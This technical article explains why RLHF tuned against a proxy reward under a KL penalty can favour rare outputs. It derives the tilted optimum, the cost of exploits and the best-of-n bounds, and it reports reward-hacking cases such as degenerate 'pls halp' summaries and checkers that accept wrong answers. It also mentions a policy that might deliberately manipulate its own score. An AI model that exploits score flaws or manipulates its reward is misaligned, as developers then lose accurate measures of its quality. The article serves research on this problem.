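# Over-optimisation of a proxy score under a KL penalty, and why it can favour outputs the base model rarely produces

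## The proxy score, the base model and the KL penalty

Over-optimisation, in machine learning, is a fall in the quality of a system's outputs while a proxy score, which only approximates quality, keeps rising. It is a particular problem for generative models, which produce text or images by sampling from a probability distribution. Developers commonly finish such a model by tuning it to raise a proxy score. Their usual safeguard is a penalty that grows as the tuned model departs from the base model, the one they started with. The departure is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. An output that the base model almost never produces incurs a larger penalty, but a high enough score can outweigh it, and nobody has checked the score on many such outputs.

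### A summariser that learned from comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a summariser that OpenAI trained using a proxy score, a base model and a KL penalty. The goal was to condense Reddit posts into fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and so to every whole text. The researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on summaries that the posters had written themselves. This produced the base model, written π0, which already writes passable summaries.

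Next they showed hired labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better, and they gathered about 65,000 such choices. On these they trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number r. The training loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(preferred summary) − r(other summary)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If one summary scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is therefore 73%. If it scores three points higher, the predicted chance is 95%. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

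In the last step, the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Practitioners call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is the policy, π. It starts as a copy of π0, and training moves it away from π0.

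Let U be the proxy score, which training raises, and V the true score, which measures what the designers want. The error is X = U − V, so U = V + X. In RLHF, the reward model supplies U. In other settings, a program that checks the output can supply it, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) points out.

X is likely to differ from zero because the reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a modest number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues tested for errors and found that when a human editor improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time. When the two candidate summaries were a post's title and the same title written twice, the model scored the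 doubled title higher in roughly four cases out of ten.

A reward model that predicted every labeller perfectly could still be wrong about V. In an earlier version of the same experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ended with a policy that copied whole sentences out of the Reddit post 71% of the time, which they had not wanted. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of posts. The researchers guessed that labellers, who had been told to punish inaccuracy, were checking for copied text because it was quick. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this gap between labels and intentions as a separate source of over-optimisation and leave it out of their experiments. There, a large reward model replaces the human labellers, and its output,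 the gold score, stands in for V.

### Why designers hold on to the base model

The most visible reason for the penalty is to keep the text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues tuned a story-continuing model to raise the score of a classifier that detects positive reviews. In one run without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", because the classifier's score did not measure whether the text was fluent English. In their sentiment and description tasks, they deliberately had labellers judge style and used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

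A coding error in the same project showed that fluent text can still be bad. The error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in force. The labellers' instructions gave sexually explicit text the lowest ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage, though its text was still readable. The researchers, who called this "maximally bad output", were asleep while the run went on.

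Another reason for the penalty is that the reward model's scores deserve some trust on text like its training data, and Stiennon and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from that data. The penalty also preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a policy with no penalty does best by giving all its probability to the single highest-scoring text. This would hold even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, so the penalty would still be useful if X were zero everywhere.

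Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a KL penalty as the most popular way of restraining RLHF, present in most implementations as of 2026. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training on long chains of reasoning that dropped the penalty. It also argues that the penalty is a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the policy may move from the base model but doesn't correct the faulty score. That description seems right, though whether the penalty is a good hedge depends on what it penalises.

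### What the penalty measures

For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty seeks the policy that maximises

E[U] − β KL(π‖π0).

The expectation E is over outputs drawn from π, and in practice developers also average over prompts. The divergence is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π0(y) ),

with the sum over all possible outputs y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the number of times likelier that y has become. KL divergence is thus the average log density ratio over what the policy actually writes, and training code estimates it from samples. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

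The coefficient β is the number of score points deducted for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues describe it as setting how much reward is needed to justify a departure of a given size. The larger of the two final summarisers, with 6.7 billion parameters, had β = 0.05 and finished 14 nats from its base model, so its final penalty was 0.7 points. On the reward model's scale, a lead of 0.7 points means that labellers should prefer the better summary about two times in three, so a modest advantage in score was enough to offset the penalty for 14 nats.

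KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of π and π0 matters. Suppose the base model writes half its summaries in the first person and half in the third, and the policy stops writing in the third person but keeps the relative proportions of the first-person summaries unchanged. Every summary it still writes has a density ratio π/π0 of 2, so KL(π‖π0) is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The third-person summaries add nothing because the average runs only over what the policy writes. If the penalty used KL(π0‖π) instead, the same change would make it infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to third-person summaries that the base model still produces.

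If the policy writes only summaries of a kind that the base model produces once in a million attempts, the divergence is at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If the policy gives any probability to an output that the base model could never produce, the divergence is infinite. The penalty therefore grows as the policy shifts probability to outputs that the base model rarely produces. However, the policy can stop producing a large part of the base model's range of outputs while the divergence stays below one nat.

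### Penalties, budgets and best-of-n

The coefficient β sets how much the policy's score is reduced per nat of KL divergence from the base model, but it doesn't fix how far the policy will diverge. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same reward model. The final KL divergence was 3.8 nats with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold.

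The alternative is a KL budget, an upper limit on KL(π‖π0) within which the policy may raise its score as far as it can. On paper the two are closely related: where a best policy within the budget exists and uses all of it, the same policy is also optimal for some value of β. In practice they behave differently, because nobody knows beforehand which β goes with which distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by up to 2% at each update, to steer the divergence to a target of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. (Strictly this is a target and not a ceiling, but it serves much the same purpose.)

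Best-of-n sampling needs no training at all. Draw n outputs from the base model, score them, and keep the one with the highest U. This too defines a policy, and if ties are negligible its divergence from the base model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-8 has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the base model, and best-of-512 only 5.2. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Best-of-n also can't produce a density ratio above n for any output, because an output must be among the n draws to be selected, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. A policy under a KL penalty has no such fixed cap.

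KL divergence from the base model, measured in nats, is not a universal measure of how hard a policy has been optimised against a score. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, though the reinforcement-learned policy had diverged further from the base model. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the true score, while a very small, well-aimed change could alter the policy's behaviour substantially with little divergence.

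### Rare, untested and bad

Discussions of the KL penalty often conflate three properties of an output: being rare under the base model, being outside the data used to train the reward model, and being bad. The first depends on π0, the second on the labelled comparisons and the third on V, and an output can have any one of them without the other two.

Rarity is more useful here as a property of sets of outputs, because every particular forty-word summary is improbable. Outputs with very high density ratios are rare under the base model even when taken together. For example, the probabilities under the policy of all outputs that it makes at least a million times likelier than the base model does add up to at most one, so their probabilities under the base model add up to at most one in a million.

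Whether outputs that the base model rarely produces are also untested depends on where the labelled examples came from. In the pipeline that *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes, labellers compare only pairs drawn from the base model. If a set of outputs has a base probability of one in a million, the chance that any of them appears in a hundred thousand draws is a little under 10%, so outputs this rare are probably untested. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) states that staying close to the base model ensures that the reward model is given only familiar kinds of text. This is too strong, because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's outputs and can stay small even when a small share of them is very strange.

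The Reddit summariser departed from that pipeline. Its labellers also judged human-written summaries, best-of-n winners with n as high as 512, and summaries from earlier policies. More than 8,000 of the comparisons used to train the final reward models were between summaries from policies already 9.4 or 19 nats from their base model. The reward models were therefore trained on many summaries that the base model would rarely produce.

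A reward model is not necessarily wrong about kinds of text on which it has not been tested. The larger reward model was trained only on Reddit posts, but it agreed with labellers on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

Outputs that the base model rarely produces can be much better than its common ones. The base model that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts was pretrained but not trained to summarise, and only 6 of the 30 summaries they checked from it contained nothing the post didn't support. The final summariser's average log density ratio was 14 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 million. Labellers gave its summaries the top mark of 7 out of 7 in 45% of cases, against 20% for the base model's, a gain it could not have made by keeping to the base model's usual outputs. The comparison is slightly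 loose, because in this test both models wrote the likeliest token at each step instead of sampling.

But the same optimisation can also produce bad outputs. Stiennon and colleagues optimised another policy against an earlier reward model until its KL divergence reached around 250 nats. It wrote the same breathless complaint for every post, with that post's details filled in, and many of the summaries ended "pls halp". These summaries were bad, and they were also rare under the base model and very different from anything the labellers had judged.

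Rare outputs are risky but not necessarily bad. A rare output can have a high U because either V or X is high, and the penalty can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on π and π0. If an optimal policy exists under the penalty, it is the base model reweighted by exp(U/β). When does that policy put much of its probability on rare outputs whose true score is low?

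## How a KL penalty prices rare outputs

Rare outputs with a low true score dominate the optimal policy when their proxy score exceeds that of other outputs by more than β ln(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of producing them. This follows from the exact form of the optimal policy. With β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points is enough for outputs that the base model produces once in a million attempts.

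### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

Σ π(y) [ U(y) − β log( π(y)/π0(y) ) ].

Let Z = Σ π0(y) exp(U(y)/β), which is the base model's average of exp(U/β), and suppose that Z is finite. (With heavy-tailed errors it can be infinite, and then no best policy exists.) Dividing by Z turns the reweighted base model into a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

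Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of U(y) in the objective, and π0 cancels, leaving

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The divergence KL(π‖π*) is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. The reweighting that produces π* is called exponential tilting.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible output. But Z is the same for all outputs to a given prompt, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

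π*(y1)/π*(y2) = [ π0(y1)/π0(y2) ] × exp( (U(y1) − U(y2))/β ).

In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this cancellation in a training method for image models. They measure each image's score against a weighted average for the same prompt, which removes the unknown Z.

In the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the optimal policy, their relative rarity under the base model enters as a plain factor, while their score difference enters through an exponential. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two outputs that are equally likely under the base model but differ by 0.1 in score. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring output e^100 (more than 10^43) times likelier than the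 other.

Since U = V + X, the tilt factors into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so a point of error raises an output's probability exactly as much as a point of true quality. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequence for image generators. If two images are equally likely under the base model and the proxy ranks the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. In the paper's demonstration, the proxy score came from software that reads text in images. The tuned model drew unrealistic, noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds, flaws the score was not designed to penalise.

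### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat it as an actual Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior, exp(U/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output, and π* is the posterior.

Their derivation assumes that scores are never positive, so exp(U) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a probability. Suppose U(y) is the log probability that a text y is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is the base model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Training a policy under the penalty approximates that posterior, because the objective derived above is a constant minus β KL(π‖π*).

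Under this reading, training can fail by choosing the wrong posterior or by approximating the right one badly. An error in the proxy score makes the posterior wrong, so a perfect optimiser would not help and might well do more harm than an imperfect one, which stops before reaching that posterior.

This view also gives β a meaning. Each point of score multiplies an output's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Under the training loss for reward models described earlier, a one-point lead means odds of 2.7 to 1 that a labeller prefers the output. Setting β to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. That would be reasonable if ten independent judges had each supplied evidence of that strength, but there is only one reward model, so the tilt counts its mistakes ten times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings,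 so it doesn't determine which β is right.

### The cost of one in a million

Take a set of outputs with total base probability p, and suppose that a policy raises the set's share to α. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply every output in the set by α/p and every output outside it by (1 − α)/(1 − p). Any further rearrangement, inside the set or outside it, only adds to the divergence. Averaging the log density ratio over the policy's outputs gives the minimum cost in nats:

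α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log( (1 − α)/(1 − p) ).

Suppose the set consists of outputs that exploit a flaw in the reward model, and p is one in a million. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all the exploits have the same proxy score and every other output scores Δ lower.

One nat of KL divergence is enough to raise the exploits' share of outputs from 0.0001% to about 9.5%, a density ratio of 95,000. Raising their share to 50% takes 6.2 nats, and raising it to 100% takes log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

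A resampling procedure shows how small the KL penalty for producing only rare outputs can be. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses "rewind-and-repeat", which draws from the base model until an output's score reaches a threshold. If the base model reaches the threshold with probability w, the procedure needs 1/w draws on average, and the resulting policy has a KL divergence of log(1/w) from the base model. If only exploits reach the threshold and the base model produces them once in a million draws, the procedure needs a million draws on average per output, but the penalty is only 13.8β, or 1.38 points at β = 0.1.

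Whether the policy goes there depends on Δ. Summing the tilted probabilities inside and outside the set gives its share at the optimum:

α/(1 − α) = [ p/(1 − p) ] × exp(Δ/β).

At β = 0.1, a proxy-score advantage of 1.38 points makes the exploits half of the policy's outputs. An advantage of 2 points makes them 99.8%, at a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats. The policy's proxy score then rises by about 2 points, while the penalty is about 1.38. If the exploits were a thousand times rarer in the base model, they would need an advantage of only 2.07 points, instead of 1.38, to make up half the outputs.

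A total divergence of 13.8 nats is also not enough to identify over-optimisation. Over a 500-token response, it averages 0.028 nats per token, as if each token the policy chose had become 2.8% more likely than under the base model. OpenAI's final summariser diverged from its base model by a similar total, 14 nats, on texts about a tenth as long, and labellers liked its summaries.

### How abruptly the share switches

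Hold the advantage at 2 points and lower β.

| β | Exploits' share of outputs | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.005% | 0.0002 |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.16 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 0.14 | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.12 | 95% | 12.8 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

A developer who chose β = 0.25 and read three hundred outputs would probably find at most one exploit, but at β = 0.10 nearly every output is an exploit.

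This happens because the KL divergence grows almost linearly with α, the exploits' share of outputs. When the share is 1%, another percentage point adds about 0.09 nats. At 50% it adds 0.14, and at 99% it adds 0.18. The increase per percentage point therefore only doubles between a policy that rarely exploits the flaw and one that almost always does. Meanwhile, each percentage point raises the score by a constant 0.02. With β = 0.25, the added penalty exceeds that gain before the share reaches 1%, and the policy stops there. With β = 0.10, the gain exceeds the added penalty all the way up to 99%.

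GX-Chen and colleagues saw the same switch in a small simulation. One group of good outputs scored 0.75 and had a log probability of −4.05 under the base model. A rarer group scored 1.0 and had a log probability of −5.95. The ratio formula predicts that the optimal policy switches from favouring the more common group to favouring the rarer one when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The switch was desirable in that simulation because the rarer outputs were better, but the formula predicts the same switch when the extra 0.25 is an error in the score.

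A real reward model is likely to have many flaws, each with its own rarity and advantage, so each set of exploits has its own switching point, near β = Δ/log(1/p). The overall decline could look gradual as the policy exploits one flaw after another. The table also describes the optimal policy under the objective, and training may stop well before reaching it.

### What the penalty does guarantee

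The policy cannot produce an output that the base model could never produce. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) treats this as a drawback, since it prevents a policy from finding solutions wholly outside the base model's range. For language models, this limit has little effect, either as a protection or as a drawback, because the standard way of computing token probabilities never gives exactly zero. Nearly every string is therefore possible, though extremely improbable.

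A fixed KL budget gives a more useful guarantee. The cost formula implies that a policy within a budget of D nats can give a set at most (D + log 2)/log(1/p) of its outputs. The limit does fall as the set gets rarer, though only as fast as 1/log(1/p). With a budget of one nat, the largest possible share is 22% for a set with a base probability of one in a thousand, 9.5% for one in a million, 5.9% for one in a billion and 4.3% for one in a trillion. Making the exploits a million times rarer, from one in a million to one in a trillion, cuts the share they can take by only a little more than half. (Under chi-squared divergence, by contrast, the cost of a given share grows in proportion to 1/p itself.)

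With a penalty instead of a budget, the guarantee depends on the range of the score. If scores differ by at most R points, the density ratio at the optimum is at most exp(R/β). For an automatic checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the largest possible ratio at β = 0.1 is about 22,000, so exploits with a total base probability of one in a million can make up at most 2.2% of the outputs. This protection comes from the bounded score as much as from the penalty, and it vanishes quickly as β falls, with the bound reaching e^1000 at β = 0.001.

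### When exploits and honest answers score the same

Pass-or-fail scoring gives all accepted outputs the same score. When two outputs have the same score, the exponential factor in the ratio of their probabilities is 1, so the optimum keeps them in the same proportion as the base model, whatever β is. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state this in *Wrong the Same Way* for training against a checker that wrongly accepts some answers. At the optimum, training raises the total probability of accepted answers without changing their relative probabilities.

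Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and exploits the checker once in a million attempts. As β approaches zero, almost every output passes, and about one in 10,000 is an exploit. Exploits and correct answers have both become a hundred times more common. At β = 0.1, exploits would need to score 0.92 points higher than correct answers to become as common as them.

The tilt towards high-scoring outputs therefore favours exploits over honest answers only where the proxy scores the exploits higher. This can happen with a learned reward model, because its scores vary continuously and have no fixed ceiling. If a checker instead gives every accepted answer the same score, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of exploits to honest answers among the accepted ones.

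The result holds for each prompt separately, but the share of exploits pooled across prompts can still change. Training raises the number of accepted answers more on some prompts than on others, so prompts where exploits always made up a large share of accepted answers may count for more in the pooled figure. In the small environment that Li and colleagues studied, this effect alone raised the pooled share of exploits by 5.7 percentage points.

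Actual training also departs from the optimum. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to multiply single digits, without a KL term. For each of 64 prompts, a checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over prompts. Training cut this share to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every prompt. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, with a standard error of 5 points, which is compatible with no change. But at a learning rate three times higher, it rose by 60 points.

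The proposed explanation for why the number of prompts accepting the same wrong answer mattered is that all the prompts share one set of weights. Training on a prompt that accepts the answer raises its probability on every prompt, and training on one that rejects it lowers that probability. When each prompt had its own copy of the model, the number of accepting prompts no longer mattered. The filter result is therefore best treated as a baseline. An increase in exploits beyond it needs another cause, such as a higher score or the way training generalises across prompts.

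### Mode collapse under the penalty

The same ratio affects variety. In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on one kind of answer when several would do. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) cites studies that observed this after training on automatically checked tasks. The penalty is meant to preserve variety and does keep more of it than training with no penalty, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that with common settings the optimum itself has little variety. If scores differ slightly and β is small, the top-scoring outputs get almost all the probability. If scores are equal, a correct answer that the base model seldom gives stays rare relative to the common one, even if β is lowered.

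*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents collapse. It proves that when the base model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too. The proof is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because nobody will ever see an output with a probability of 10^−43, even though that probability is above zero.

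*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the direction of the divergence. Minimising KL(π‖target) is often said to settle on one peak of a target that has several. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this happens when the policy is too simple to match the target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two humps. A flexible model can match both humps, so the result depends on whether the target has two. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising the average score, which the penalty only counteracts. That agrees with the tilt, in which β sets the balance between score and penalty. It also agrees with a result in *RSPO* (2025), where a penalty of this kind increased the variety of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses. According to the paper, the base model's likely outputs were already varied,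 and staying near them kept that variety.

The formula for the optimum does not explain every training result. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer "1" or "2", with full reward for either. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. Unless the base model was extremely lopsided, this result contradicts the formula, which predicts that the two answers keep their original proportions. A few runs even settled on "2". Li and colleagues offer a likely explanation. When two answers earn the same score, plain gradient training increases the lead of whichever is currently more probable, so small chance differences early in a run could decide which answer the model settles on.

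As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues replace the score of every output that scores above a threshold. The new score rises as the output's base probability falls, by exactly enough to cancel the penalty for rarity. All outputs above the threshold then have equal probability at the optimum. With this change, many runs in the "1" or "2" task learned to give both answers about equally often.

This recovers good answers that the base model rarely produces, but if the score is faulty, an exploit that scores above the threshold gets the same probability as any good answer, however rare it was. The one test relevant to this risk is mildly reassuring. On open-ended chat, a second reward model not used in training gave the method's outputs an average score of 1.45, compared with 1.28 for a standard algorithm with about the same training score. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference could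 be due to chance, but there is no sign of exploitation.

### Best-of-n in the same terms

Best-of-n sampling also reweights the base model, by a different rule. Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n produces y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

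It follows that the density ratio comes close to its cap of n only for outputs at the very top of the ranking.

The usual formula for the divergence treats each output's rank as a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers has density n u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers state it as exact. The formula treats rank as continuous, but real outputs are discrete, each with its own nonzero probability. It is nearly exact if n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1, because repeated draws of the same output are then improbable. With two equally likely outputs, however, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

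In the one-in-a-million example, if the exploits are the top-scoring outputs, best-of-6 returns one about six times in a million, with a KL divergence from the base model of at most 0.96 nats. A policy with a divergence of one nat could produce exploits 9.5% of the time if it raised only their probability. At n = 60,000, best-of-n has a divergence of about 10 nats and returns an exploit 5.8% of the time, while a policy that raised only the exploits' probability could reach 76% with the same divergence. Best-of-n needs roughly 693,000 draws for exploits to make up half of its outputs.

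Best-of-n limits density ratios, but this lowers its win rate surprisingly little. Beirami and colleagues define win rate as the chance that a method's output outscores a fresh one from the base model. In their small worked examples, best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence, so a method doesn't need enormous density ratios to beat the base model's typical output. Those ratios matter when the size of the score counts as well as the ranking, as it does under exponential tilting. Raising the exploits' advantage from 2 points to 200 changes nothing in best-of-n, where they already rank first, but it multiplies their odds by exp(198/β) in the tilted policy.

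## Goodhart's law, and why scores fail on rare outputs

Whether a KL penalty lets bad outputs through depends on where the proxy score is wrong. The examples so far assumed that the proxy scores exploits wrongly, and Goodhart's law gives reasons to expect such errors. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A better-known later wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Among a base model's ordinary outputs, those with a high proxy score U tend to have a high true score V. Training a policy to raise U puts pressure on that regularity.

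### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The law does not explain why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value selects for both. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but height is an imperfect predictor of skill.

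In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal over the range where people have observed it, but selecting for high proxy scores leads outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so its readings become a poor guide to damage in the worst storms.

The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when someone raises the proxy without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' marks by changing them in the register, without teaching the students anything.

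In the adversarial variant, other agents with their own goals respond to the choice of proxy. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what the original law described. The objection seems fair, because noise alone doesn't make the regularity collapse.

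### What noise alone does to the true score

Suppose that, under the base model, V and the error X are independent and both follow normal distributions. Then V and U = V + X are jointly normal, and the expected value of V is a straight line in U with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Independence makes the covariance equal to Var(V), and Var(U) equal to Var(V) + Var(X). Hence

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

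Gao and colleagues state this identity and prove that it holds approximately when V is normal and the error is non-normal but stays within narrow limits.

If Var(V) = 0.8 and Var(X) = 0.2, and both have mean zero, an output with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true score of 1.6. Only one in a million of the base model's outputs has a proxy score of 4.75 or more, and an output at 4.75 has an expected true score of 3.8. The gap between proxy score and expected true score grows from 0.4 to 0.95, but under these assumptions the rarest high-scoring outputs still have the highest expected true scores.

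A noisier score makes the line flatter but does not turn it downwards. If the error had 99 times the variance of the true score, each extra point of U would still add 0.01 to the expected V. Noise of this kind can therefore make the true score rise less than the proxy, but it cannot make the true score fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the true score did eventually fall, so they concluded that either the errors did not have the assumed distribution or another mechanism was at work.

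If we drop independence and let V and X be jointly normal but correlated, the slope becomes (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/Var(U). This is negative only if the proxy already ranks ordinary outputs the wrong way round, in which case the true score would fall from the start. For the true score to rise and then fall, the relationship between the proxy and the true score must be nonlinear. Heavy-tailed errors can make it nonlinear, and so can a score that behaves differently on unfamiliar outputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising is useless or harmful.

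*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. With the variances above, that means multiplying every score by 0.8. Under a KL penalty, this changes the tilt from exp(U/β) to exp(0.8U/β), which is the same as keeping the scores and raising β from 0.1 to 0.125. This slightly larger β fully corrects for independent Gaussian noise, but it works poorly for an error confined to rare outputs, where the right correction would be to lower a few scores by 2 points and leave the rest alone.

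### Which variants need rare outputs

The regressional variant occurs at any distance from the base model. Best-of-2 can at most double any output's probability, but with the variances above it raises the average proxy score by 0.56 and the average true score by only 0.45, because it also selects for noise in the proxy.

Causal failures don't require rare outputs either. Gao and colleagues imagine that long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long, and that the reward model has learned to score length. Suppose that a tenth of the base model's answers are long merely because they contain padding. A policy that writes nothing else has a density ratio of 10 and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, and padded answers were never rare. (Manheim and Garrabrant would not necessarily call this causal. They reserve the term for interventions, and they class a mistake about causes under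 pure selection as regressional or extremal. Best-of-n only selects, while gradient training changes how the model writes and is closer to an intervention.)

An adversary can also exploit a proxy using cases that look ordinary. A farmed cobra looks like a wild one, and even a modest bounty may make farming profitable. For a language model, the adversarial case would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its own score. Gao and colleagues judged that the models in their 2022 experiments were not capable of this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that are.

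The extremal variant concerns rare outputs, because it arises only when the policy leaves the range where the score was known to work. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fits well in the familiar range but badly outside it. In a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some boundary, so even a proxy that fits perfectly inside the boundary would mislead outside it.

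Answer length can also illustrate model insufficiency. Let L be the number of words in an answer, and suppose the true score is V = 0.1L − 0.001L², which rises until 50 words and then falls. Labellers have compared only answers of 5 to 15 words. A reward model that can fit only a straight line will settle close to U = 0.1 + 0.08L, whose error never exceeds 0.025 over the labelled range.

A policy trained against this score writes increasingly long answers. Going from 10 words to 50 raises V from 0.9 to 2.5, but U is already too high at 4.1. At 100 words, V is back to zero and U has reached 8.1. The first unfamiliar answers are better than anything in the data, but the score doesn't show where the improvement stops.

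*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases. The tilted optimum can also change sharply, since a small reduction in β can move most of its probability onto exploits.

### From error on base samples to error under the policy

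Developers normally test a reward model on outputs like those it was trained on. In the simplest case these come from the base model, and E_π0[X²], the average squared error over base-model outputs, summarises the result. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the quality of a reward model in this way. What matters after training, however, is the average error over the policy's outputs, E_π[X]. To connect the two, write the second as an average over the base model:

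E_π[X] = Σ π(y) X(y) = Σ π0(y) × [π(y)/π0(y)] × X(y).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the two average squares. One of these is E_π0[X²]. The other is the base model's average of the squared density ratio, and since π0 × (π/π0)² = π × (π/π0), it equals the policy's average of the density ratio itself. Call that C. Then

|E_π[X]| ≤ √( E_π0[X²] × C ).

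A larger value of C means worse coverage. C is 1 when the policy equals the base model, and 2 when the policy produces only half of the base model's outputs, in their original proportions.

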